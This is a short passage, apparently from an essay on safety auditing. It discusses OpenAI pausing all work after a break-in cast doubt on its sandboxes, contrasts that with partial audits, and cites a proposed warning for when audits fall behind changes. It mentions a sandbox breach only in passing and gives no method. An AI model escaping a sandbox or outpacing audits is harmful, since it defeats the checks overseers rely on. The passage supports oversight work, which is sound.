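OpenAI cleared the work piece by piece, as in a partial audit, but paused all of it first. This disrupts more work but is safer, because unchecked workloads stay off. In a partial audit, the elements that the auditor doesn't reach normally carry on as before. Pausing everything first makes sense when one failure has cast doubt on a protection that everything relies on, as the break-in did for OpenAI's sandboxes, but it would be excessive for a routine update to the shuttle's door software.

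Teams also need to notice when audits can't keep pace with changes. Ratiu and colleagues propose a warning for when an indicator is violated again before anyone has finished analysing the last violation. They treat this as a sign that the safety team is saturated and that the operator should act immediately. The same rule would work for updates, so developers should delay a release if they haven't finished auditing the last one. OpenAI says that its requirements slow down its releases, and a developer whose audits never delay a release has reason to wonder whether it is checking enough.
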